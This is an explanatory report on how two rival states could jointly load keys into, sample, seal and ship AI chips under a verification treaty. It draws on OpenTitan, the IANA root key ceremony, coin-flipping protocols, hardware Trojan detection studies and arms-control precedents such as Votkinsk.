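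B's computer also sends every chip a fresh random number to sign, and checks the signature against the chip's row. This confirms that a device connected to the socket holds the private key, but not that the device is a genuine die. To show that, OpenTitan's test plan uses a 32-byte secret that the tester writes into each chip at wafer test. The chip hashes the secret together with the public key, and the loading equipment, which has the same secret, recomputes the hash. Anyone who copied those secrets at wafer test could get a false die onto the list.

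Normally, users rely on the designer's certificate to identify genuine chips, so anyone who stole the signing key could certify chips that never existed. Flashbots sees a similar weakness in attestation services, the registries that confirm a chip's signature, because users must trust them not to issue fake certificates. Under the treaty, a certificate for a key that isn't on the joint list would be invalid. Changes to the list, such as removing the 50 chips sent for destructive examination, would also need both sides' signatures.

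### Ending test mode

The chip has to leave test mode before it gets its secrets, and OpenTitan offers three exits from the test states:

| State | Test circuits | Debug access | Back door to permanent memory | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test (unlocked) | Open | Open | Open | All those below, or a locked test state |
| Development | Closed | Open | Closed | Return, scrap |
| Production | Closed | Closed | Closed | Return, scrap |
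| Production end | Closed | Closed | Closed | Scrap |
| Return | Open | Open | Open | Scrap |

The return state lets the designer investigate a faulty chip that a customer has sent back. Moving a chip there from production requires a token unique to that chip, and the hardware first erases the owner's data. The chip's keys also depend on its state, so it can't recreate its old identity in the return state. These protections are good, but a treaty chip doesn't need to rely on them, because no token can reopen a chip in the production end state. However, if chips in that state start failing in a data centre, neither country's engineers can use the debug port to find out why.

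The work on each chip could go in this order:

1. The loading box tries the test and debug commands, which should still work.
2. It sends the exit token and requests production end. The chip writes the new state into permanent memory and shuts down its functions until it restarts.
3. The box restarts the chip and reads its state.
4. It repeats the commands from step 1 and asks the chip to go back to a test state. Every attempt should fail.
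5. The loading program creates the key and locks the memory that holds it.
6. The chip sends out its identity number, public key and check value. Both states' computers record the row, and B's runs the signing check.
7. The box installs the shipping firmware, turns off the remaining manufacturing functions, restarts the chip and repeats steps 3 and 4 and the signing check.

Without step 1, the witnesses couldn't tell a closed port from a broken cable. Step 4 uses up some of the chip's limited state changes. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, a chip allows 24 in its lifetime, and failed attempts count. Four go to leaving the raw state, locking for transport, unlocking and moving to the production end state. The two requests to go back use two more, leaving 18, one of which the chip needs for scrapping at the end of its life.

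A refusal shows that the documented way in is closed. A chip with a second, hidden way in would refuse the same requests, and B could hope to find the extra circuitry only by taking samples apart.

Caliptra needs one more check because, according to CHIPS Alliance, it has eight slots for public keys whose holders can unlock debug access while the chip is in its production state. The witnesses would have to confirm that these slots are unusable or hold only keys that the two states control jointly.

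### How the internet's root key ceremony works

The best-documented witnessed key ceremony protects the root zone, the top level of the system that turns internet names into addresses. Software around the world relies on one key, the key signing key, to verify the keys that sign the root zone. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) looks after it for ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, at two sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

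IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires a quarterly key ceremony with a written script of each person's steps. An administrator carries out most of them. An internal witness, also from the operator's side, checks the administrator's actions against the script and records every deviation. Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room or the safe room.

One safe holds the HSMs that contain the key. Another holds deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the HSMs, sealed in tamper-evident bags. Different people have the combinations to the two safes. Opening a deposit box takes two physical keys, one from the administrator and one from a cryptographic officer, a member of the technical community who doesn't work for ICANN. Each site has seven officers, and IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* says that three cards are enough to activate an HSM. An outside auditor attends,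 and members of the public can apply to watch.

When the HSM generates a new key, the administrator announces the key's hash to the witnesses. The company that maintains the root zone also sends its own keys for signing, and one of its staff may read out the hash of that request, in person or by speakerphone.

Viewers can follow the ceremony online. The record of IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56*, from February 2025, includes the script, camera footage, signing logs and the signing computer's operating system with its hash. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 32* also includes the annotated script. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the objectives of the ceremony of 12 August 2026 were to sign the keys for the last quarter of the year and destroy two HSMs. IANA (2026) reports that auditors have found no exceptions in how the key is managed for sixteen audits in a row.

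A faulty safe delayed the fortieth root key signing ceremony. According to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), staff found a fault in the safe's mechanism on 11 February 2020, the day before the ceremony was due. Technicians had come to replace the locks because the manufacturer was ending support for them. They changed the first without trouble, but the second failed, and APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) shows them drilling into the safe. On 15 February, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and the ceremony would start that night.

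IANA had a complete backup site, and it told the outside officers about the fault immediately. State A's site may have no such backup. If the lock on the chip cage jammed, B's inspectors, who were guarding the cage, would have to watch A's technicians drill into it.

Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that, because of the pandemic, four community representatives sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who stood in for them at the April 2020 ceremony. This kept the system running, but it gave the operator both keys to those boxes. B could never send its keys to A, so it would need replacement inspectors on call.

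### What doesn't carry over to 10,000 chips

In the root ceremony, a room full of people handles one key, but the chips come through too quickly for people to handle each one. At 10,000 chips a day, each chip gets 8.6 seconds, and at 10,000 an hour it gets 0.36 seconds. Reading one hash aloud takes about half a minute, so reading the hashes for all 10,050 chips would take about 84 hours. Machines therefore have to process each chip, and the witnesses can only verify the machines, the loading program and the finished list.

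The internal witness at the root ceremony can write up each exception by hand, but a lot would have too many. If one chip in 500 hung partway through, a lot of 10,000 would have 20 hung chips, and an inspector at the end of a shift would soon approve them without checking. The states would have to agree beforehand on a fixed rule, for example that the box restarts a chip once and rejects it if it hangs again.

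A ceremony does suit the few keys that everything else depends on, such as those that sign the list and the firmware. But the three-of-seven card rule wouldn't work for two rivals, because one state would always hold at least four cards and could act alone. They would need a rule like two of A's three cards plus two of B's three, so that both had to take part.

### Who may sign firmware

Anyone who can later replace a chip's software can undo the ceremony's protections, because malicious firmware can make the chip sign a false report without reading the private key. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the designer signs the first replaceable layer of software and the chip's owner signs the layers above it. The designer can also endorse a new owner, unless the manufacturer has fixed the owner permanently. If the designer is a company in state A, that state could order it to sign anything.

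OpenTitan partly guards against substituted firmware by mixing a hash of the first software layer into the chip's identity. A chip with a different first layer would have a different public key, which wouldn't be on the joint list. During manufacture, however, a setting lets the loading program supply that hash, and the test plan changes the setting afterwards. If someone didn't change it, a program with the designer's signature could presumably pass as the agreed firmware. Step 7 should therefore include checking this setting. A key made by adding three numbers has no such link to the software, so the designers would have to build one in.

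The safeguard also makes legitimate updates laborious. Replacing the first layer on 10,000 chips would mean collecting 10,000 new public keys from data centres in both countries.

A better arrangement is for the chip to reject firmware unless both states have signed it. Caliptra has separate places for the hashes of a vendor's key and an owner's key, so each state could hold one of the keys. The factory writes those hashes into the chip, so the witnesses can compare them with the agreed values. They should also confirm that Caliptra's protection against reinstalling old firmware is on, because a single setting can turn it off.

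Requiring both states to sign firmware updates gives each a veto. If the chips needed regular updates to keep working, as in one version of flexHEG, either state could shut them down alone by refusing to sign. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends instead that several parties approve any enforcement action. The chips should therefore keep running on their existing firmware if an update isn't signed. The drawback is that a security hole stays open until both states agree to close it, and a state that had already found the hole would have a reason to delay.

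### Revoking keys

If someone steals a chip's private key, the states need to remove its public key from the list. OpenTitan lets the designer publish a list of revoked certificates. If A held that power, it could revoke all of B's chips within hours. If both states had to agree, the state behind a theft could block the revocation. One compromise is to let either state suspend up to 100 chips for 30 days while the joint panel investigates. The machines would keep running, but their reports wouldn't count.

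Replacing a signing key takes longer. ICANN first published the new root key on 11 January 2025, and it replaced the old one on 11 October 2026. According to ICANN, software has to see a new key for 30 days before trusting it automatically. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says the change went to plan, although ICANN was assessing reports that it had affected some systems. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. Until then, IANA can still postpone or reverse the change.

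Two years is reasonable for a planned key replacement but far too slow after a key theft. Caliptra has 16 slots for vendor keys, which the factory fills, and each key can be permanently revoked later. The two states could load spare keys into the treaty chips while the witnesses are present. After a theft, they would sign new firmware with a spare key, and that firmware would revoke the stolen one.

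## Choosing samples that neither side can predict

Because a hardware Trojan can survive both the final test and the key loading, the two states also need to take some chips apart. Dorschel and colleagues explain that the practical high-resolution methods destroy the chip and require expensive equipment and many hours of work, so examiners can check only a sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise proposes checking a small number of randomly selected chips. In the example lot, the two states give up 50 of the 10,050 passing chips.

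The states have to draw the sample after both have signed the list of chips. If A knew the 50 serial numbers earlier, it could put untampered chips under those numbers and rig others. B can't pick the sample alone, because A would worry that B's agents had planted Trojans at the foundry and that B would avoid sampling those chips, or that B would choose a chip it had doctored and then accuse A.

As with the testers, the draw protects only against tampering that happened before it, so the other 10,000 chips have to stay in the double-locked cage until they leave.

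### Flipping a coin with a rival

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to flip a coin to decide who gets the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads over the phone and then hear Alice tell him he has lost. A common solution is for each side to commit to a secret number by publishing its hash before either reveals anything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a proposed device that would monitor an AI data centre's traffic for a treaty. Each side would bring its own number generator.

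For the chip lot, the protocol could go like this:

1. Both states sign the list of chips, numbered 1 to 10,050, and agree on the rule in step 6.
2. Each state generates a secret 256-bit number on its own equipment.
3. Each state puts its name and the lot number in front of the secret number, hashes the whole string and gives the other a signed copy of the hash.
4. When both have the other's hash, they reveal their numbers. Each recalculates the other's hash to check that the number hasn't changed.
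5. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101.
6. They add a 1 to the end of the combined number, hash it, divide the result by 10,050 and take the remainder plus one as the position of the first sampled chip. They repeat this with 2, 3 and so on, skipping repeats, until they have 50 chips.

If either secret number is random, the combined number is random too, so each state needs to trust only its own generator. Anyone with the two numbers and the list can rerun the draw in a second.

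The secret numbers have to be long. If each state picked a number between 1 and 10,050, B could hash all 10,050 possibilities, see which one matched A's hash and choose its own number to get the sample it wanted. The state's name in step 3 is also necessary. Without it, B could submit a copy of A's hash, wait for A to reveal its number and then reveal the same one. The two numbers would cancel out to a string of zeros, so B would have known the sample from the start.

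### When one side won't reveal

One side has to reveal first. If B does, A can work out the 50 positions before it reveals anything. When one of its rigged chips is among them, A can claim that its computer has crashed and ask for a new draw. If A has rigged 100 chips, a fair draw would include at least one of them 39% of the time. Allowing A one restart without penalty cuts that to 15%.

Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that two parties can't fully solve this by exchanging more messages. One of them can always bias the result by stopping early, and the possible bias shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

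Because the witnesses at the test site share a room, each state could write its number on paper before step 4, seal it in an envelope and put it in a box with two locks, one from each state. If A's computer crashes, the witnesses open the box to recover its number. If A refuses to unlock the box, the whole lot of chips should fail. A milder penalty, such as letting B pick the sample, would give A the second draw it wanted, at the same 39% risk. A could still sacrifice the lot to avoid exposure, so the joint panel should investigate any refusal as a suspected violation.

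A neutral third participant would also help, because Cleve's limit doesn't apply when more than half of the participants are honest. Each participant could give the other two shares of its number that they can check, and those two could combine their shares to recover the number if its owner refused to reveal it.

### Dice, drawn lots and public numbers

Witnesses in the same room may not need hashes. Each could bring a ten-sided die. They would roll both dice at once under a clear cover, add the two digits and keep the last digit of the sum, so a 7 and an 8 give 5. If one die is fair, the result is fair, even if the other is loaded. Twenty rolls produce a 20-digit number that can replace the combined number in step 6. Nobody can withhold a number, because both dice are on the table, but a witness could claim that a die had landed at an angle, so the states need a rule for that before the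 first roll.

Drawing lots from a sealed drum is just as easy to follow. But someone has to make 10,050 tokens, and the witnesses have to check that they are all there and that none feels heavier or colder than the rest.

Dice rolls convince only people who saw them or who trust the video. A third state might suspect A and B of faking the rolls together. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots' forum, proposes a more public method. The manufacturer would register every chip in a batch on a public ledger. A randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers, would then choose the chips to destroy. Whistleblowers could also name suspicious chips if they put down a deposit. Similarly, A and B could let their inspectors add a few chips they distrust to the sample, such as any that passed through a handler that jammed.

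Anyone can check a draw from a randomness beacon afterwards, but the beacon's operator sees the number first and might be able to choose it. The US agency NIST has run such a beacon, and a rival of the United States would be unlikely to accept it as the only source. Lottery results and closing share prices have a similar weakness, because a government may be able to influence them.

Mixing a beacon number with the dice still leaves room for cheating. If the beacon number comes last, the beacon's operator can see the dice and choose a number that gives the sample it wants. If the beacon number comes first, A and B can fake the dice rolls to do the same. It would be simpler for the third state to send a witness with a third die.

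### The odds of catching rigged chips

If each chip independently has a chance *p* of being sampled, the chance that the sample misses all *n* rigged chips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it includes at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one finished device in 1,000. They calculate that this would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63% of the time. The arithmetic is right (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 63%), but their footnote mislabels the formula as the probability that none of the devices is sampled, which is actually 37%.

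At that rate, inspectors would sample only ten chips from the example lot. A sample of 50 is about one chip in 200. The table shows the chance that the sample contains at least one rigged chip.

| Rigged chips in the lot | 50 sampled | 500 sampled | 2,600 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 26% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 600 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

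To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten rigged chips, the states would have to destroy about a quarter of the lot. To still ship 10,000 chips, the factory would need to make about 13,500 good ones.

Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for data-centre records. With 3,200 random checks, a verifier has a 96% chance of finding misreporting that affects 0.1% of the records, however many records there are. A computer can check a record without using it up, but in the example lot, where 0.1% is ten chips, 3,200 checks would destroy nearly a third of the chips.

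The first row of the table is the most worrying, because Aarne and Petrie think stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device. A sample of 50 would miss that device 99.5% of the time, and no affordable sample would do much better.

### When the examiners miss the Trojan

The table assumes that examiners recognise every rigged chip they open. If they recognise each one with probability *d*, the chance of exposing any given rigged chip is *pd*, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. With 600 rigged chips and *d* at one half, the chance of exposing at least one falls from 95% to 78%.

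But this assumes that each miss is independent of the others, as when a speck of dust hides a Trojan on one chip. If the microscope can't show a certain kind of Trojan, the examiners will miss it in every chip. Then *d* is the chance that the method can reveal this Trojan at all, and it multiplies the whole result. In the same example, the chance of detection falls to about 47%.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a test in which researchers compared microscope images of four chips with their design files. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them altered the design files, and the others looked for the differences without knowing where they were. They found 37 of 40, and all three misses were on the most advanced chip, at 28 nanometres. They also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million building blocks.

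Dorschel and colleagues later applied a better method to the same images and found all 40 changes. However, nobody had chosen those changes to be as hard to see as possible. An informed attacker would use the look-alike building blocks mentioned earlier. When Dorschel and colleagues tested the most similar pairs at 90, 40 and 28 nanometres, even their method was almost useless.

They also showed what such a swap could do to Ibex, the open-source processor core inside OpenTitan. Changing two blocks in a 28-nanometre layout, or three in a 65-nanometre one, made the core run every program with the highest privileges. They made these changes only in the design files and did not manufacture the chips. A test that tried a forbidden operation would expose this Trojan, but a Trojan that waited for a trigger would be harder to catch and would take more swaps to build. If *d* is close to zero, the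 states could destroy the whole lot and find nothing.

The two states could measure *d* for their own laboratories. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggests slipping deliberately altered chips into the sample to catch lazy examiners. But the manufacturer would have to help make them, which might give attackers a new way to interfere. The Bochum trick avoids this by altering the drawings instead of the chips. Each state could secretly change a few blocks in the drawings its examiners use, commit to the changes with a hash, and count how many the examiners find.

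Cost also limits how many chips examiners can fully image. Aarne and Petrie would test how every sampled device behaves and whether its tamper circuit disables it, but might fully image only some. Imaging only ten of the 50 sampled chips would cut the chance of finding at least one of 100 rigged chips from 39% to under 10%.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests saving time by stripping several copies down to different layers and scanning them all at once. This works if every chip has the same Trojan. If only a few are rigged, the examiners would find the Trojan only if they had stripped one of those chips down to the layer that contains it.

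### Whether the risk would deter a cheat

A 39% chance of catching 100 rigged chips is too low to keep every bad chip out, but it may be good enough to persuade A not to try. Aumann and Lindell developed this idea for cryptography in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Their covert adversary will cheat in any way it can but doesn't want to be caught. A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε.

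Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol resembles destructive sampling. One party sends two encrypted copies of a computation, and the second party opens one at random to check it and uses the remaining copy. If one copy is rigged, the chance of exposure is one in two. With ten copies, nine of them opened, the chance rises to nine in ten. Aumann and Lindell stress that cheating can still succeed under their definition.

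Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies the argument to AI treaties. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the expected gain. To deter A from rigging 100 chips, that loss has to be about two and a half times the expected gain. It has to be 20 times the gain for ten chips and 200 times for one. The risk of detection accumulates across lots, so rigging one chip in each of 100 lots carries the same 39% risk as rigging 100 chips in one lot.

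The argument fails if the prize is large enough, and stealing a leading AI model might be worth almost any embarrassment. It also fails if A plans to leave the treaty soon, because exposure would then do it little harm. It applies better to governments than to a bribed engineer who expects someone else to take the blame.

An attacker can also try its methods privately on a replica and use only those that work reliably, as Cankaya points out. A could buy the same microscopes as B, examine its own Trojans and plant only the ones it couldn't find. The chance of detection would then be far lower than in the table. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing some details of verification and keeping others confidential. B could therefore keep some of its imaging methods secret.

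Deterrence also weakens if A can explain away a finding. A mismatch between a chip and its drawing might be a Trojan, a manufacturing defect or a laboratory error. If B treated every mismatch as cheating, false alarms would soon wreck the treaty. Cankaya wants both sides to use trials to learn which false alarms are common, and to agree on an investigation process that ends by finding either error or malice.

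### Proof after the chip is gone

Cryptographers have extended the covert-adversary model so that whoever catches a cheater also gets a certificate that will convince outsiders and that nobody can forge to frame an honest party. A dissected chip is much weaker evidence. If B announces that chip 4,417 contained a Trojan, B's laboratory will already have removed the layers that showed it, and A can reply that B doctored the images.

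The two states could split the sample, with 20 chips for each state's laboratory and ten in a sealed reserve. Anti-doping laboratories similarly keep a second bottle of an athlete's urine and open it if the athlete disputes the result. Both bottles contain the same urine, but two chips from one lot may differ. If 100 chips in the lot are rigged and B finds one, there is less than a 10% chance that the reserve contains another. The reserve can settle a dispute about a flaw in most of the chips, but it is little help if only a few dies were swapped.

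Splitting also shrinks the sample that each side trusts. If B trusts only its own laboratory, it has 20 chips instead of 50, and its chance of catching at least one of the 100 rigged chips falls from 39% to 18%.

The states could avoid this by examining all 50 chips together and signing the images of each layer before removing it. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* compares examining chips in public to recounting votes. It also asks whether examiners could stop halfway and keep the rest of the chip as evidence. A half-dissected chip can no longer prove its identity by signing, so the witnesses could have the chip produce one last signature and then engrave its serial number on the silicon before the first cut. But a joint examination would show A exactly what B's microscopes can see, which would help A rehearse.

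### Sending chips where nobody can predict

A single rigged chip will probably escape the sample, but A still needs it to reach the right place. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer as random a collection of devices as possible, so that nobody could count on buying a compromised batch.

Suppose the model that A wants to steal is in a data centre that will receive one of the 100 cases. If the states assign chips to cases at random, one rigged chip has only a 1% chance of getting there. To have a 50% chance of getting at least one there, A would have to rig 69 chips, and the sample of 50 would then include at least one of them 29% of the time. For a 95% chance, A would have to rig about 300, and the sample would include at least one 78% of the time. Random assignment therefore makes sampling more effective, because A has to rig many chips to have a good chance of getting one to the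 data centre.

This fails if A can move chips after delivery, for example between two of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of devices, with random visits to check that each owner still has them, and perhaps requiring devices to report their approximate location. Routing also does little if A only needs a rigged chip to land somewhere in its own territory. If half the cases go to A, rigging five chips gives it a 97% chance of receiving at least one, and the sample would have less than a 3% chance of catching any of them.

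The states have to assign the chips one by one. The 10,400 chips reach final test in 26 cases. Suppose each state has a test site and the witnesses toss a coin for each case to decide where it goes. If A packs all 20 of its swapped dice into one case, there is an even chance that all of them go to A's own site. If the witnesses toss for each chip instead, the chance is the one in a million worked out earlier.

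The same applies to the 100 shipping cases, where a machine can arrange the chips in an order set by a second round of dice. The witnesses should roll those dice just before packing, because otherwise A's staff would know in advance which chips in the cage were going to B. As the trays fill, each state's computer can read the chips' identity numbers and compare them with the drawn order.

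## Sealing, storing and shipping under joint custody

Once the dice have decided which chips share a case, the two states have to keep the cases intact until someone installs the chips. They need joint custody, an arrangement under which neither side can reach an item without the other's consent or knowledge. For the 100 cases of the example lot, the work could go like this:

1. The operator packs 100 chips into a hard case in front of both witnesses. Each state's computer saves a packing list with the case number and the 100 identity numbers.
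2. Each witness puts one of their own state's seals across the lid and photographs both seals.
3. The cases go into a store with two locks, one from each state. Both witnesses sign a log whenever they open it.
4. On the day of shipment, the witnesses compare every seal with its photograph, load the cases and get the carrier's signature for each case number.
5. At the data centre, inspectors from both states compare the seals again before anyone cuts them.
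6. The inspectors check each chip's identity by repeating the signing check from the key loading and comparing the result with the signed key list and the packing list. Technicians install the chips that pass.

| Step | Who could get at the chips | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Packing | The operator or a witness, by palming a chip and leaving another | The identity check, if the substitute lacks the right key |
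| Sealing | Either witness, by using a seal that opens and closes cleanly | The other state's seal |
| Storage | Anyone with both keys, or with a way through the wall | The seals on the cases |
| Journey | The driver, or police and customs officers on the route | The seals, and perhaps a late arrival |
| Receipt | The data centre's staff, if the case arrives before the inspectors | The seals, or the fact that someone has already cut them |
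| Installation | The technicians handling loose chips | A second identity check once each chip is in its machine |

The identity check catches most substitutes even if the seals look perfect, because a chip of another design can't sign with a key on the list. The seals are meant to catch a thief who removes chips, tampers with them and puts them back. A good laboratory might also read the private key out of a chip and build it into an altered copy, which would pass the identity check. Simultaneous reports from two devices with the same key might reveal the copy, but a careful thief would destroy the original.

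The risk therefore depends heavily on how long an attacker could spend with the chips. If a laboratory needs two weeks to extract a key, a three-day journey is too short for the attack, even with poor seals, but six months in storage is more than enough. The states should ship the chips soon after packing. Each should also keep its own copies of the seal photographs away from the site, since anyone who could replace both a seal and its only photograph would leave no trace.

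At three minutes each, attaching and photographing the 200 seals takes ten hours. Comparing the seals with their photographs, at a minute each, takes three hours and 20 minutes at loading and again on receipt. The identity check, at ten seconds a chip, takes about 17 minutes per case, or 28 hours for the lot. Packing the chips in ten cases of 1,000 would cut the sealing work to a tenth, but it would raise the chance of a rigged chip reaching the data centre its maker wanted from one in 100 to one in ten.

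### Whose seals to use

A seal from state A alone would not assure B that the case had stayed closed, because A could open it and put on another seal with the same number. A seal from B alone would leave A with the same problem. If each state adds its own seal, a cheat has to forge the other side's, though A would have B's seals on its own territory to study.

A may not want B's seals on cases that travel into its data centres, because a seal could hide a transmitter or a tracking device. The parties face a familiar choice between equipment that the host can certify and equipment that the inspecting party can authenticate.

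In the 2009 warhead exercise, the host, Torland, supplied the seals. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, the inspectors made each seal unique by mixing glitter into an adhesive at their own work station and applying it shortly before use. The glitter set in a random pattern, so Torland couldn't swap a seal for a duplicate. Under the agreed procedure, Torland's staff were to attach the seals while the inspectors watched. The inspectors later compared the patterns at their work station, using their own software to switch quickly between old and new photographs.

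This is a good compromise, because the host knows what is in the seal and only has to check some glue and glitter. But the host still supplied the equipment inside the high-security area, and a dishonest host could rig the camera to return the old photograph. B's witness could put a freshly written number beside each seal, as the American observers of AVNG did. Since the outside of a chip case isn't secret, A could also examine B's camera and then let B use it.

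The seals did less well. The inspectors put them on containers and on the inside of the building, where some peeled off the painted walls over time. The glitter was hard to photograph on seals in awkward positions. Putting on and checking so many seals took a long time, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal vehicles to their own satisfaction. Comparing the photographs worked very well, though participants disagreed about how far to rely on a person's eye, and the two governments suggested automating the comparison. They thought the seals might be adequate for a short time, but over a longer period the host could use the resources of a whole state to find a weakness.

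The inspectors also said they had rushed the job and should have studied the area first. For the chips, the two states can do much of this study beforehand. They can choose a case with a smooth, unpainted lid and leave trial seals on it for as long as the real ones will have to last. They can also seal the cases rather than the lorry.

NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, describes similar work with the United Kingdom. An exercise in 2008 showed the value of software that lines up the first photograph of a seal with later ones, and the need for monitoring teams to brief each other carefully at shift changes. At the chip store, B's night witness would need to know which seals already had a frayed corner that afternoon. In the 2011 exercise, a British host took the reference photograph while an American inspector watched. It also drew attention to the conflict between certification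 and authentication, even though the two allies can share nuclear secrets.

The states could settle the conflict by random selection, as with the testers. Suppose B brings 120 of its own seals, and A picks 20 at random and cuts them open. If B had hidden trackers in 12 of them, A would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If B had hidden only one, the chance would fall to 17%. A could do the same with the glitter and glue, which are cheaper and easier to examine.

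### On the road

Because vehicles are hard to seal, each state may want its own couriers to travel with the cases. Suppose the 100 cases go to 20 data centres, each trip takes three days, and each state sends two couriers so that one can sleep. Each state would then need 120 working days of courier time, about a month's work for six people.

Couriers also help when officials have a legal right to open the cases. A customs officer who cuts a seal to look for drugs leaves the same evidence as a thief. The treaty could exempt the cases from customs inspection, or require a courier from each state to be present at any inspection. If the couriers had to leave a lorry at a border overnight, the seals would be their only evidence of whether anyone had opened the cases.

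The START treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, set useful rules for shipments of this kind. Each side could ship monitoring equipment into the other's country, and the State Department's *Procedures for Delivering and Examining Equipment and Supplies Transported by Inspection Airplanes* sets out how. The monitoring side sent an inventory at least ten days ahead. If the host examined the cargo on arrival, the monitors repacked it and both sides sealed it. At the destination, both sides checked the seals, and the monitors opened the containers in front of an escort. The monitors could watch the cargo whenever it moved between vehicles, and could watch it inside the vehicle during an unforeseen delay.

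Under the same rule, couriers could follow the chips in a car instead of riding with them. But they would still need to keep the lorry in sight, because it could stop anywhere on an open road.

### The gate at Votkinsk

The closest precedent for rivals sharing control of a factory's output is the American inspection post outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. The plant had worked on both, and inspectors could not easily tell an SS-25 in its canister from an SS-20 by looking at the railcar. American inspectors took up their post at the gate in July 1988, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

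The Soviet side owned the missiles, the railcars and the fence, while the Americans ran the gate, including its traffic lights, barriers and cameras. The Americans planned to scan the missiles with CargoScan, a large X-ray machine. The rules are in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989.

The machine was allowed to image only an agreed part of the missile. To check this, Soviet staff put radiation detectors on the railcar before each scan. The two sides jointly controlled the tamper-resistant container that held the detectors. Before a scan, an inspector and an escort confirmed that every detector read zero, then exposed two of them, chosen at random, to a known amount of radiation. If the beam strayed outside the agreed area, the inspectors had to erase the image in front of the Soviet side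 and start again. An inspector and an escort signed both paper copies of each image.

The memorandum also covered breakdowns. If the inspectors couldn't repair the machine within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan, unless the Soviet side had caused the fault or neither side could have prevented it. This gave the Americans a reason to keep the machine working and the Soviets a reason not to sabotage it. A chip site could use a similar rule for a broken seal reader or camera.

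CargoScan was a joint project. According to the official American history, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet engineers laid the foundation and built the rail spur and a shielding wall. The Americans supplied the machine and installed the X-ray source in January 1990. Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and operating procedures before anyone could use the machine.

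In late February, the Soviets raised concerns about storing the images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered each point by citing the treaty and the memorandum, but the Soviets disagreed. On 1 March a railcar came out carrying a missile. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. According to FAS, both sides agreed to move it into a building inside the American compound, where the inspectors kept it under constant watch while the two governments discussed the problem.

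The arrangement lasted until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar out. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had the inspectors take photographs and asked to look inside the missile's canister. The Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left that day after only manual inspections, despite American objections.

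Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. A small team from each side then spent five days at the plant and settled on changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the machine's capabilities within the agreed rules. By the end of March the machine was scanning railcars.

The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The episode ended well largely because both governments wanted it to. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reviews disputes under this and other treaties. It finds that settling them successfully often depends more on politics than on technique, and above all on whether the parties still think arms control serves their security.

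The nine days in the American compound show how much joint custody depends on the host. B's lock on the store in state A would work only as long as A chose to respect it. The Americans could still check a missile by opening its canister, but nobody can spot a Trojan by looking into a case of chips.

B would have a remedy that the Americans lacked, because the two states could list every chip's public key as inactive until inspectors from both sides sign for its delivery. If A drove off with ten cases, their 1,000 chips could not produce valid reports under the treaty. A could still take the chips apart to practise attacks, but its data centres would be short of chips. The rule would also let B hold up A's data centres by refusing to sign, so the treaty would need a deadline for signing and the joint panel to settle disputes.

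### Instruments in the other side's storeroom

Inspectors often leave equipment in the host's country between visits, which gives the host weeks alone with it. The INF memorandum dealt with this by having radiation detectors stored where they entered the country. The *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, part of START, allowed each side to store equipment similarly. In the New START treaty of 2010, the *Annex on Inspection Activities* also covered instruments supplied by the host.

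| Item | Who held it | Locks and seals | If something looked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF radiation detectors | The host, in a room that needed two keys | The inspectors' own, on the containers | Inspectors used an intact set. If someone had tampered with every container, they used a detector they had brought, after the host examined it |
| START inspection equipment | The host, in a room that neither side could enter alone | The inspectors' own, on the containers | The host could impound a suspicious item in a store that needed both sides to open |
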